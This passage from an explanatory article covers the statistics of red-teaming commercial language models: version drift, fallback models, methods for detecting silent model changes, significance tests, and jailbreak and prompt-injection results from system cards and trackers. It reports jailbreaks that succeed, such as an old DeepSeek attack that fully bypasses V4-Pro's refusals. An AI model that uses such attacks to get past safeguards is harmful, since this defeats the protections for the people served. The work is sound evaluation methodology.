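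Faults in the serving software provide more direct evidence. Chishti and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2025 report on three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 even though users had changed nothing. One bug inserted wrong characters into replies. Another misrouted 16% of requests at its worst point, so a test with 1,000 attempts at that time could have included about 160 misrouted requests.

Chishti and colleagues then ran their own small test, giving 25 programming prompts to several Claude models. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. They suggest that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure without announcing it. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, through the chat website, which doesn't show exact model versions or sampling settings. Some prompts also passed in one run and failed in another,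 so chance could explain the change, as in the earlier example of Monday and Tuesday.

### Who refused, the filter or the model?

When the target system blocks a request, the tester doesn't learn whether the model would have refused it. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests. A classifier blocks 95, and the model refuses one of the remaining five and answers the other four. The whole system's attack success rate is 4%, but that does not mean the model refuses 96% of harmful requests. The tester only saw the model refuse one request out of five, and those five are not a random sample, as with the filtered replies in the previous section.

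Comparisons between closed and open models can mix up these two kinds of protection. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced a safety index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, and runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers. This matches what a motivated attacker would face, because anyone who runs open weights can leave out the filters. But a closed model may score higher because of its filters, even if its weights are no safer. The article therefore treats refusals by the API separately from refusals by the model.

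A tester can do the same if the harness stores the right fields. On Anthropic's service, both kinds of refusal can arrive as a normal response with the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that a separate category field shows which classifier blocked the request. If that field is empty, the tester should record the source of the refusal as unknown. A model can also decline in the text of its reply, which only the judge will detect.

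The category can also show that a block was unrelated to the harmful goal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists a category for requests that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning. Telling the model to write down its thoughts before answering can trigger this category, even if the instruction is in the system prompt or a tool description. A harness that adds such an instruction to every prompt may cause refusals that the tester counts as successful defences.

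With fallback turned on, the harness also needs to record which model wrote each answer. In API responses, the "model" field gives this, and another field lists every model attempted. Claude Code, the programming agent, instead recorded the switch in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which tasks Opus 4.8 had answered. Anthropic's default fallback chooses a model by type of refusal, using recommendations that can change, so runs are easier to reproduce when the request names the fallback models.

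After one switch to the fallback model, Anthropic's service usually sends later turns in the conversation straight to that model for about an hour. Suppose a ten-turn attack triggers a classifier on turn three and succeeds on turn ten. The successful reply probably came from the fallback model, and Fable 5 may never have received the final request. A harness that records the model name only at the start would attribute the reply to the wrong model.

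The host can add its own filters. Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default for OpenAI models, and Abraham and Bucknall note that OpenAI's own API does not include this filtering. The same attack could therefore fail on Azure and succeed through OpenAI's API, even when both run the same GPT-5 snapshot.

### Tests on earlier checkpoints

Developers start testing before a model is finished, so some published results describe a checkpoint that users never receive. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of an Anthropic model. Outside testers shared their initial findings with Anthropic, which compared them with its own results for the snapshots and the final versions. Early access gives the developer time to fix problems, but later training or a new filter can change the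 success rate, remove a failure found in the snapshot, or introduce a new one.

Developers' own reports can also combine results from different snapshots of a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that its evaluations used the final released snapshot. But Abraham and Bucknall found that some measures of dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Taking the maximum is sensible for a developer who wants to know the worst the model could do, but it does not estimate the released system's success rate. The maximum is also biased upwards by chance. If five snapshots all had a true success rate of 10% and each faced 100 goals, the highest of the five measured rates would be about 13.5% on average.

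In other reports, readers cannot tell which checkpoint the developer tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while OpenAI's API offers snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not identify which snapshot produced which result. If outsiders measure a different failure rate, they cannot tell whether the model changed after OpenAI's tests or they tested a different model from the start.

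### When an alias moves during a test

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts through an alias, and halfway through, the provider switches the alias from a model with a 2% success rate to one with a 10% rate. The expected result is 10 successes from the first model and 50 from the second, or 6% overall. The Wilson interval for that result, 4.7% to 7.6%, excludes both models' true rates, and more attempts in the same proportions would only narrow it.

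The order of the goals can add a second error. If the harness ran all the hacking goals first and all the fraud goals afterwards, the hacking goals would have a 2% success rate and the fraud goals 10%. The tester might conclude that the target is five times as vulnerable to fraud requests, although the real difference is between the two models. Running the goals in random order would spread the model change across both categories, but the overall rate would still combine results from both models.

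If the harness stored the name of the answering model with each attempt, the tester could separate the results and report 2% and 10%. This works only if the response gives the exact snapshot. If it gives only the alias, and the provider offers a way to look up the alias's current snapshot, the tester can check it before and after the run and discard or split the run if it has changed. Without such a lookup, the tester can record the time of each attempt and compare it with the provider's changelog. This gives only an approximate dividing line, because the changelog may list just a date and the provider may switch its servers over gradually.

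## Did the model change, or was it chance?

A stored model name is not enough to identify the system tested if the provider has changed something behind it. When an attack works one week and fails the next, a tester needs separate data to check whether a different system is answering and whether the attack's success rate has changed. Harmless prompts can test for a different system at little expense and without a judge, but only attack attempts can show a change in the success rate. Either change can happen without the other. For example, a provider can move a model to new hardware without affecting its refusals, and a new filter can block an attack without changing the answers to harmless prompts.

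*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to evaluate the work of AI agents and calculated a "coupling" score from the results. The score averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs of the same protocol in June. The difference is far too large to be chance, and the paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. But a harness that had stopped reading the replies correctly could also produce eight exact zeros. Records of the model's behaviour on the same simple, harmless prompts in May and June would have been better evidence of an update.

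### Log-probability tracking

On request, some services return the chosen token with a list of the 5 to 20 most probable tokens and their log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the softmax probabilities at temperature 1. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these numbers to detect model changes. The tester sends N requests, each containing only the letter "x" and asking for one output token with its list. Later, the tester collects another N lists in the same way.

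For every token that appears in any list, the software averages the log-probability over the earlier replies and over the later ones. If a token is missing from a list, it gets the lowest value in that list. The test statistic is the average difference:

S = (1/m) × Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here m is the number of tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i.

S is almost never zero, even for an unchanged model, because the rounding differences described earlier also change log-probabilities. Over two weeks, the values that GPT-4.1 returned for "x" fluctuated around a steady average. A permutation test accounts for this noise. The software pools all 2N lists, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of N and recalculates S. If nothing has changed, "earlier" and "later" are arbitrary labels, so the real S should be similar to the shuffled ones. The p-value is the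 share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one.

Suppose one token has log-probabilities of −0.70, −0.71 and −0.72 in three early replies and −0.79, −0.80 and −0.81 in three later ones. The averages differ by 0.09. There are 20 ways to split the six values into an early group and a later group of three each, and only two of them give a difference that large, so the p-value is 10%. With ten replies in each group there are 184,756 possible splits, and if every early value were again higher than every later one, the p-value would be about 0.00001.

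To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 slightly altered versions of each of five open models. Some had extra training on as little as one conversation, and others had a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, even though the training conversation had nothing to do with the letter "x". Fine-tuning usually changes all the weights a little, so it shifts the model's probabilities on unrelated prompts too. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, was harder to detect. After one step, it had moved one model's weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning.

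Across all the altered models, log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915. The AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions gave 0.878, but the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap, so the clearer advantage of log-probability tracking is its cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling for a year costs $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $332 with the algebra questions. The $0.14 covers only one request an hour, so collecting ten new replies takes ten hours.

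The main limitation is access. OpenRouter is a gateway to models from many providers, and each of its endpoints is one model served by one provider. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Access can also disappear. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter stopped accepting requests for fewer than 16 tokens.

Frequent checks also need a stricter alarm threshold. An hourly test at the 5% level would produce about 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and raised an alarm only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, but none has been confirmed. Of the four providers they are known to have asked, two declined to give details and two did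 not reply.

### Detecting a change from text alone

Most endpoints return only text. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had several models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features such as length, emotional tone and how predictable the text was to GPT-2, an older model. They compared two sets of texts on one feature with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each value of the feature, the test compares the share of texts in each set that fall below it. The test statistic is the largest gap between those shares. If 40% of the old texts and 52% of the new ones have fewer than 150 words, and the gap is smaller at every other length, the statistic is 0.12.

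With 22,000 texts in each set, a gap of about 0.013 in predictability is significant at the 5% level. Two of the OpenAI models differed by 0.365, so the test easily distinguished them. When only 1% of the texts came from the other model, the gap shrank to about 0.004, too small for the test to detect. The test did detect differences of 4 and 5 percentage points in the mixture. Detecting 1% would take roughly 280,000 texts per set by the same arithmetic, so this method is a poor way to catch a gradual switch from one model to another.

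An earlier method needs far fewer texts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from both the service and a trusted copy of the model. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic compares similarity within each set to similarity between the sets:

distance = (mean within set 1) + (mean within set 2) − 2 × (mean between the sets)

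If both sets of replies come from the same model, the expected distance between them is zero. With 250 replies per set, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as compressed weights or hidden watermarks. In the summer of 2024, it found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models differed from the weights Meta had released, and each check cost less than $1. The test had an AUC of only 0.670 on the altered models in the log-probability study, which were often much closer to the originals.

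The B3IT method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) detects model changes from text alone, with nearly the sensitivity of log-probabilities. It looks for prompts on which the model's top two tokens are almost exactly tied. The two-option formula from earlier explains why these prompts are sensitive. At a temperature of 0.01, two tied tokens each have a 50% chance. If an update lowers one of them by 0.05 logits, its chance falls to 0.7%. A token that trails by 4 logits has practically no chance before or after the update, so an ordinary prompt would not reveal the update.

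To find such prompts, the software sends short random inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then records 50 replies to each of five prompts and later compares them with three new replies to each. This method gave an AUC of 0.90 on a similar set of altered models, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best older text-based method would have cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. About three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one usable prompt.

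Two other methods use questions with very short answers, such as picking a random number. Models strongly favor certain answers, which differ from model to model, so the distribution of a model's answers works as a fingerprint. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compare the counts with a stored fingerprint of the genuine model. For the four models in their cost analysis, the test was right in more than 99.5% of checks. It can also identify which of several known models is answering, or estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used one-word answers in four languages to fingerprint 165 models for a total of $34.44.

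| Method | Replies per check | Reported performance | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 10 | AUC 0.915 on small changes | $0.14 a year for one request an hour |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on text features | Thousands | Separates models, misses a 1% mixture | Not comparable |
| Model Equality Testing | About 250 | 77.4% median power | Under $1 per check |
| B3IT | 15 | AUC 0.90 on small changes | $2.20 a year of hourly checks |
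| Miao and colleagues | 250 | Over 99.5% correct for whole-model swaps | $0.003 to $0.048 per check |
| Bruckner | About 120 | 10.6% error rate for whole-model swaps | About $0.21 for a full fingerprint |

The figures in the third column come from tasks of very different difficulty. Detecting that a provider has replaced one model with another is much easier than detecting one step of fine-tuning, so the 99.5% does not mean the multiple-choice method is the most sensitive. All these methods compare distributions of replies. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts them with a stricter check, in which a tester with a trusted copy of the model repeats the generation with the same seed and compares the tokens.

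### Why an alarm need not mean a less safe model

A very sensitive test also reacts to changes that hardly matter. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah et al., 2026) describes a monitoring service that sends 800 short requests for each fingerprint. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about a model hosted by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. In the log-probability study, one alarm came from an endpoint whose tokens had changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer.

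The test can also flag a model when only its instructions have changed. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but added instructions or changed its settings. With moderate changes, such as asking for answers in lowercase letters, the test flagged DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time. A tester who adds a system prompt between two fingerprints could therefore wrongly conclude that the provider has replaced the model.

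Some alarms do occur because the model has changed. B3IT's developers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a changelog entry from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. Testers should repeat any red-team test of the old model after such a switch, although the fingerprint cannot show whether the new model refuses more or less often.

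A model's safety behavior can change even if its fingerprint does not. A filter that blocks only harmful requests has no effect on the reply to "x" or the choice of a random number. Bruckner deliberately leaves refusals out of the fingerprint so that updates to a safety layer do not disturb it. This helps identify the model, but the method can miss the changes that matter most to a red-teamer. A service could also recognize the test prompts and send only those to the original model.

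An alarm is most useful for deciding when to rerun the attacks and at which date to split the stored attempts into two groups.

### Three successes in 20, then none in 20

Suppose an attack on one goal succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts against an old version and in none of 20 against a new one. The developer says that the vulnerability is fixed. Fisher's exact test asks how surprising this result would be if the version made no difference. In that case, three of the 40 attempts would have succeeded anyway, and chance alone decided which version they fell on. The probability that all three fell on the old version is:

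C(20, 3) / C(40, 3) = 1,140 / 9,880 = 11.5%

If the versions were identical, all three would have been just as likely to fall on the new version, which would have been equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 0.23. A difference this large would occur in almost a quarter of such comparisons between identical versions, so the test does not show whether the fix worked.

The old rate of 15% is an estimate from 20 attempts, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 3% to 38%. Treating it as exact is a common shortcut that makes the evidence of a change look stronger than it is. If the true rate were exactly 15%, 20 failures in a row would occur only 3.9% of the time, but if it had always been 5%, they would occur 36% of the time.

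With 20 attempts per version and no successes on the new one, the attack would need at least five successes on the old version for a p-value below 0.05. If the true rate really fell from 15% to 5%, this test would detect the drop only about 7% of the time. The sample-size formula given earlier shows what an 80% chance would take:

n = 7.84 × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.10² ≈ 137

That is about 140 attempts per version, or closer to 160 with Fisher's test, which is slightly conservative. This is usually feasible for a single goal, but with a long list of goals, improving the test design helps more than adding attempts.

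### Running both versions side by side

In the better design, the tester requests both versions by their snapshot names and tests them during the same period. The harness lists every combination of goal and version and runs them in random order. If the provider updates a filter halfway through, the update affects both versions about equally. If the tester had run the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, a filter update between the two runs would look like a difference between the models.

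Both versions should get the same goals, prompts, settings and number of attempts, and the harness must not reuse stored replies. The tester should save all replies and have one judge score them together without knowing which version wrote each one. *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search results with AI judges, stores the judge's identity with every run because the model behind a commercial endpoint can change without notice. Scoring the replies together makes such a change less likely to bias the comparison.

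Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's errors then cancel out if they are the same for both versions. But the errors may differ, because a judge can misread one model's style more often than another's, as in the earlier example of two equally safe systems. The tester should therefore have people check some replies from each version.

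Because both versions face the same goals, the tester can compare them in pairs. Suppose each version gets one attempt at each of 100 goals, with these invented results:

| | New version: attack succeeds | New version: attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version: attack succeeds | 6 | 10 |
| Old version: attack fails | 2 | 82 |

The attack success rate fell from 16% to 8%. McNemar's test uses only the 12 goals, out of 100, on which the versions disagree. If the versions were equally vulnerable, each of these goals would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 is 3.9%, so the difference is significant at the 5% level. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, would give a p-value of about 0.13 for the same rates. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses McNemar's test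 to compare detectors of AI-written text. It calculates the exact coin-toss probability when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and an approximation when there are more.

Pairing can't compensate for a very small sample. If the earlier 3 and 0 successes had come from one attempt at each of 20 shared goals, the versions would differ on only three goals, all in favour of the new version, and the p-value would be 0.25.

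With several attempts per goal, the tester can calculate the difference between the two models' success shares for each goal and average these differences. A permutation test then works much as it does for log-probabilities. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for evaluating models, randomly swaps the two models' labels for each test item, recalculates the difference, and counts how often the result is at least as large as the observed difference. If some goals are variants of one request, the tester should swap the labels for the whole group together. Kaplan also treats the six paraphrases of each question as one unit.

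#### Checking the test against itself

A further check is to compare a version with itself. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying AI systems safely, proposes measuring drift as the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions. Random sampling makes this share greater than zero even if nothing has changed. If an attack on a goal succeeds with probability p, two independent attempts will have different outcomes with probability:

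2 × p × (1 − p)

If an attack goal succeeds on 30% of attempts, two attempts on an unchanged model will give different results 42% of the time. A tester who saw 42% of such goals change after an update would have no evidence of drift. Kaplan recommends a "null test", which draws two separate samples from the same model to measure how much apparent change is noise. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did something similar in their study of ChatGPT and found that the same version gave different answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

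If a test finds no difference, the report should state how large a change the test could have missed. Suppose the outcomes differ on ten of 100 goals, where five succeed only with one version and five only with the other. The measured difference is zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points, so the true success rate could still have risen from 10% to 15%, for example.

The reasoning setting also matters. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen model on medical advice with different shares of subtly harmful advice, then asked them unrelated questions about self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests. With reasoning turned on, even a model whose training advice was three-quarters harmful behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning turned off, the same models gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. The experiment covered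 only one reasoning model, but it is a good reason to compare versions at both settings if users can choose between them.

Even a perfect side-by-side test compares the two models together with everything the provider runs with them, including filters. If the provider uses stricter filters for the newer snapshot, the difference in success rates includes the effect of those filters.

### Looking for changes in hundreds of goals

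A tester with 300 goals may want to know on which ones the model's behavior changed. If the tester runs a separate test for each goal, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the model will appear to have become safer or more dangerous on about 15 goals even if nothing has changed.

The Bonferroni correction, which Dima and colleagues use when they test many text features at once, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 300 goals, the level falls from 5% to 0.017%. With 20 attempts per version, a drop to zero successes on a goal is significant at this level only if the attack succeeded at least 11 times on the old version. The correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses many real changes.

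The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 10% × i / 300, where i is its position in the list. It then flags every goal up to that position as changed. If the tests are independent, at most 10% of the flagged goals will be false alarms on average. This suits a developer who wants a list of goals to investigate and can accept a few false alarms.

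It is usually better to plan one overall comparison and treat the results for single goals as leads for a second test. But an overall average can hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour and found clear shifts in two of them, although the combined score did not change. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two kinds and reported only the results from those questions. Reusing the old questions would have counted the lucky results that had made those two kinds stand out.

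### Why retested attacks seem to stop working

As described earlier, a useless fix can look effective by chance when a developer reruns only the attacks that succeeded. Rerunning the attacks that failed can have the opposite effect, because some may succeed by chance and make an unchanged model look worse. Suppose a suite has 300 goals, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success for 240 of them and a 50% chance for the other 60. One attempt per goal produces about 12 successes in the larger group and 30 in the smaller one, or about 42 in total.

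The developer changes nothing and retests those 42 goals. About 16 attacks succeed, so the success rate on this list seems to have dropped from 100% to 37%. If the developer had also retested the other 258 goals, where the attack failed in the first run, the attack would have succeeded on about 26 of them, again giving a total of about 42. The apparent fixes in the first group and the apparent new vulnerabilities in the second are both regression to the mean. Results selected for being extreme tend to be closer to average the next time.

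To avoid this, the tester can use the first run only to choose the goals, then calculate both versions' success rates from new attempts at those goals. In the example, about 16 attacks would succeed on each version, and the apparent improvement would disappear.

New attempts do not remove every effect of selection. If an attacker refined the prompts against the old version, they may work less well on the new one because they were tailored to the old one. Prompts refined against the new version might work as often as the original prompts did on the old version. RADE proposes testing each update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one, which partly addresses this problem. The permanent set shows whether known failures have returned, and the fresh set covers requests that nobody has yet adapted the system to.

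### A jailbreak that survived a new DeepSeek model

An old attack that still works is much easier to interpret than one that has stopped working. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The researchers then tried a jailbreak from social media that had been created for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unmodified on V4-Pro, with a 100% success rate across the tested domains.

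The old attack's success is strong evidence that the new model still had the old weakness, even without a precise comparison with V3.2 or a large number of attempts. For example, if an attack succeeds in 20 of 20 independent attempts, its true success rate is very likely above 86%. If it failed in all 20, the rate could still be 14%, and a small change to the prompt might make it work again. Reusing an old attack unchanged is therefore a good way to find an unfixed problem, but if the attack fails, that is only weak evidence of a fix.

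The published results cover only V4-Pro, so they cannot show whether it is more or less vulnerable than V3.2. A side-by-side test could show this, and it is still possible because both models' weights are public. Struppek and colleagues point out that the weights' lasting availability is also a danger, since nobody can patch copies already downloaded.

The result is also specific to the version that DeepSeek's own service was running in May. Fireworks' *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* describes a later build, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and reports that it refused none of 840 security tasks. Those tasks came from a different test, which measures how well a model handles real software vulnerabilities. New attempts are needed to find out whether the old jailbreak works on the August build.

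### When the old version is gone

If the provider has retired the old version, the tester cannot run the two side by side but can still make a weaker comparison using the stored results. Suppose 3 of 20 recorded attempts succeeded on the old version, and none of 200 new attempts at the same goal succeed on the new one. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.0007, so the success rate has almost certainly fallen. This holds only if the tester did not pick the goal because of those three successes and fixed the number of new attempts in advance.

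Even when chance is an unlikely explanation, a difference between two test runs doesn't prove that the model's weights changed. The filters, serving software, harness or judge may have changed between the runs. The tester can rule out a change of judge by rescoring the stored replies together with the new ones.

A third model can help show whether the test itself has changed. Suppose the tester ran the same goals against an open-weight model at the time of the original test and can still run that model on the same machine. If attacks succeeded 20% of the time then and still do, the harness and the judge probably work as they did before. If the rate has dropped to 10%, part of the new version's apparent improvement may come from changes in the test. This check cannot detect changes in the provider's filters, because requests to the open-weight model never pass through them.

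If another host still offers the retired model, a fingerprint taken before the retirement can help check whether it is the same model. A match is good evidence that the weights are similar, but weak evidence about the host's filters. A mismatch is harder to interpret because different hardware or a hidden system prompt could also cause it.

Without old replies or a comparable old rate, the tester can measure how vulnerable the new version is but cannot say whether it has improved. A published safety report may not provide the missing comparison. Abraham and Bucknall consider such a report traceable only if it names a unique version, that version is still available through the API, and the method is detailed enough for outsiders to repeat. Retiring a version permanently rules out the second condition. The notice period before a shutdown is therefore the last chance to run both versions together,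 store every reply and fingerprint the old version.

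## What do developers, evaluators and regulators report about attempts and versions?

Most people rely on published results rather than testing commercial models themselves. To interpret a success rate, they need five details: the number of attempts and how the tester counted them, the uncertainty, the judge, the exact model version, and the sampling and safeguard settings. Developers, independent evaluators and regulators now all give these details some attention, but they cover some details much better than others.

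### What system cards disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results at several attempt counts. In one test, the security company Gray Swan used 1,810 prompt-injection attacks, the technique behind agent hijacking. The card charts the chance of at least one success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, that chance was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For another test, in which attackers adapt over several turns, OpenAI plots how often the model stays safe on all n attempts, which is one minus the chance that at least one of them succeeds.

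The card also reports a much lower figure for prompt injection from OpenAI's internal test, where Astra resisted 99.79% of queries, an attack success rate of 0.21%. The number of attempts cannot explain the whole gap. With an average success rate of 0.21% per attempt, the any-of-15 rate would be at most 3.1%, which it would reach if every attack had the same chance of success. The attacks or the set-up must therefore differ too. One likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra to resist the kind of attacks made by GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in the internal test, whereas Gray Swan's attacks came from its public competitions.

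OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, but the text gives none for the 8.5% figure. The shading in Gray Swan's chart marks different attempt counts, not error bars. The section on these attacks explains what counts as harmful help, but it doesn't name the judge, report the judge's error rates or give a dated snapshot name. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests on the model without its production filters, while Gray Swan tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint".

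OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch, and that its judges, policies and test sets change over time. Sol's score on its own card and Astra's score on the new card could therefore come from different tests.

The choice of prompts can also exaggerate an improvement. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. According to the card, attacker models wrote the fixed jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse. If the cyber figures come from prompts of this kind, part of the gap reflects how OpenAI built the test. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes them a fair test of whether Astra learned to resist unfamiliar attacks. But the older models are still at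 a disadvantage if that attacker also targeted them.

Anthropic has published prompt-injection success rates for up to 200 attempts. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down results by the agent's environment, the number of attempts and the safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the agent operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

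These four figures all describe the same model, and they show why a card should give more than the one-attempt rate. As in CAISI's hijacking tests, about a fifth of the attacks never succeeded even without safeguards, so the chance of success per attempt must have varied widely from attack to attack.

In tests of Anthropic's later models, a fallback model sometimes answered instead of the named model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post about the system card for the previous version, paddo (2026) reports that every successful attack in the card's own tests ran on the fallback model. Those successes are evidence of weaknesses in the product, but not in Fable 5.1's own weights. paddo also reports that the safeguards lowered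 Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, by about five percentage points, although the tasks were harmless and had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

Developers sometimes correct system cards after publishing them. Two days after publishing the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and corrected the reasoning effort for one result from "max" to "high", according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026). OpenAI revised Astra's health scores 19 days after publication because of a misconfigured test. Citations of system cards should therefore include the date of the edition.

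Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported automated safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of giving the rates themselves. This is less informative because a ten-point improvement could mean a fall in failures from 40% to 30% or from 11% to 1%. Readers also cannot work out how retries would affect either model.

Changes to safeguards can also make a system card outdated. The June tests came before two such changes. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier Anthropic added for Fable 5's return in July blocked the jailbreak that led to the US restrictions in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms.

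### What the public trackers measure

Each independent tracker applies one method to models from several developers, which removes some of these problems, but the trackers measure different things. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often attacks succeed. FAR.AI's leaderboard, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), estimates the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak. Artificial Analysis combines refusals and helpful answers into one safety score.

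| Tracker | Published figure | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, chemical misuse | Chance of a break within one attempt: 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra | Lower |
| Timm and colleagues | Cost of finding one reusable jailbreak: $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Higher |
| Artificial Analysis | One score from five tests of harmful and harmless requests | Higher |

#### Gray Swan's one-attempt rates

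Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests include both single messages and longer conversations. On chemical misuse, an attempt was about four times as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. We can't infer from this which model would better resist someone who retries. Depending on how the successes are spread over the goals, the share of goals achieved at least once in 20 attempts could be anywhere from 5.7% to 69% for Gemini and from 1.4% to 25% for Astra.

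The word "attempt" also needs a definition. Results from Gray Swan's public competitions include a break rate per attempt, and one set counts 5.7 million user messages as attempts, with 157,308 breaks, or 2.8%. If someone breaks a model on the tenth message of a conversation, the rate is 10% per message but 100% per conversation. Competition rates also depend on participants' skill and persistence. In those results, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model.

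#### FAR.AI's cost of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI looks for attacks that a person could reuse. Timm and colleagues divided known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks and combined these into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-designed ones. They call an attack universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of a model's test goals in one domain, such as cybersecurity. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight goals per domain. If it succeeded on at least four, they tried it on 24 new goals, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72.

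Among the random attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the expert's attacks, the counts were 385 and 231 out of 500. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the leaderboard gives only a lower limit for the cost of attacking those two models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, puts that cost at more than $14,000. The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are useful for comparing models but are not market prices.

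If 1,000 random attacks produce no jailbreak, the rule of three implies that up to about 0.3% of possible attacks could still work. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000 working attacks. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. They describe the test as a minimum standard, and a model that passes it may still be insecure.

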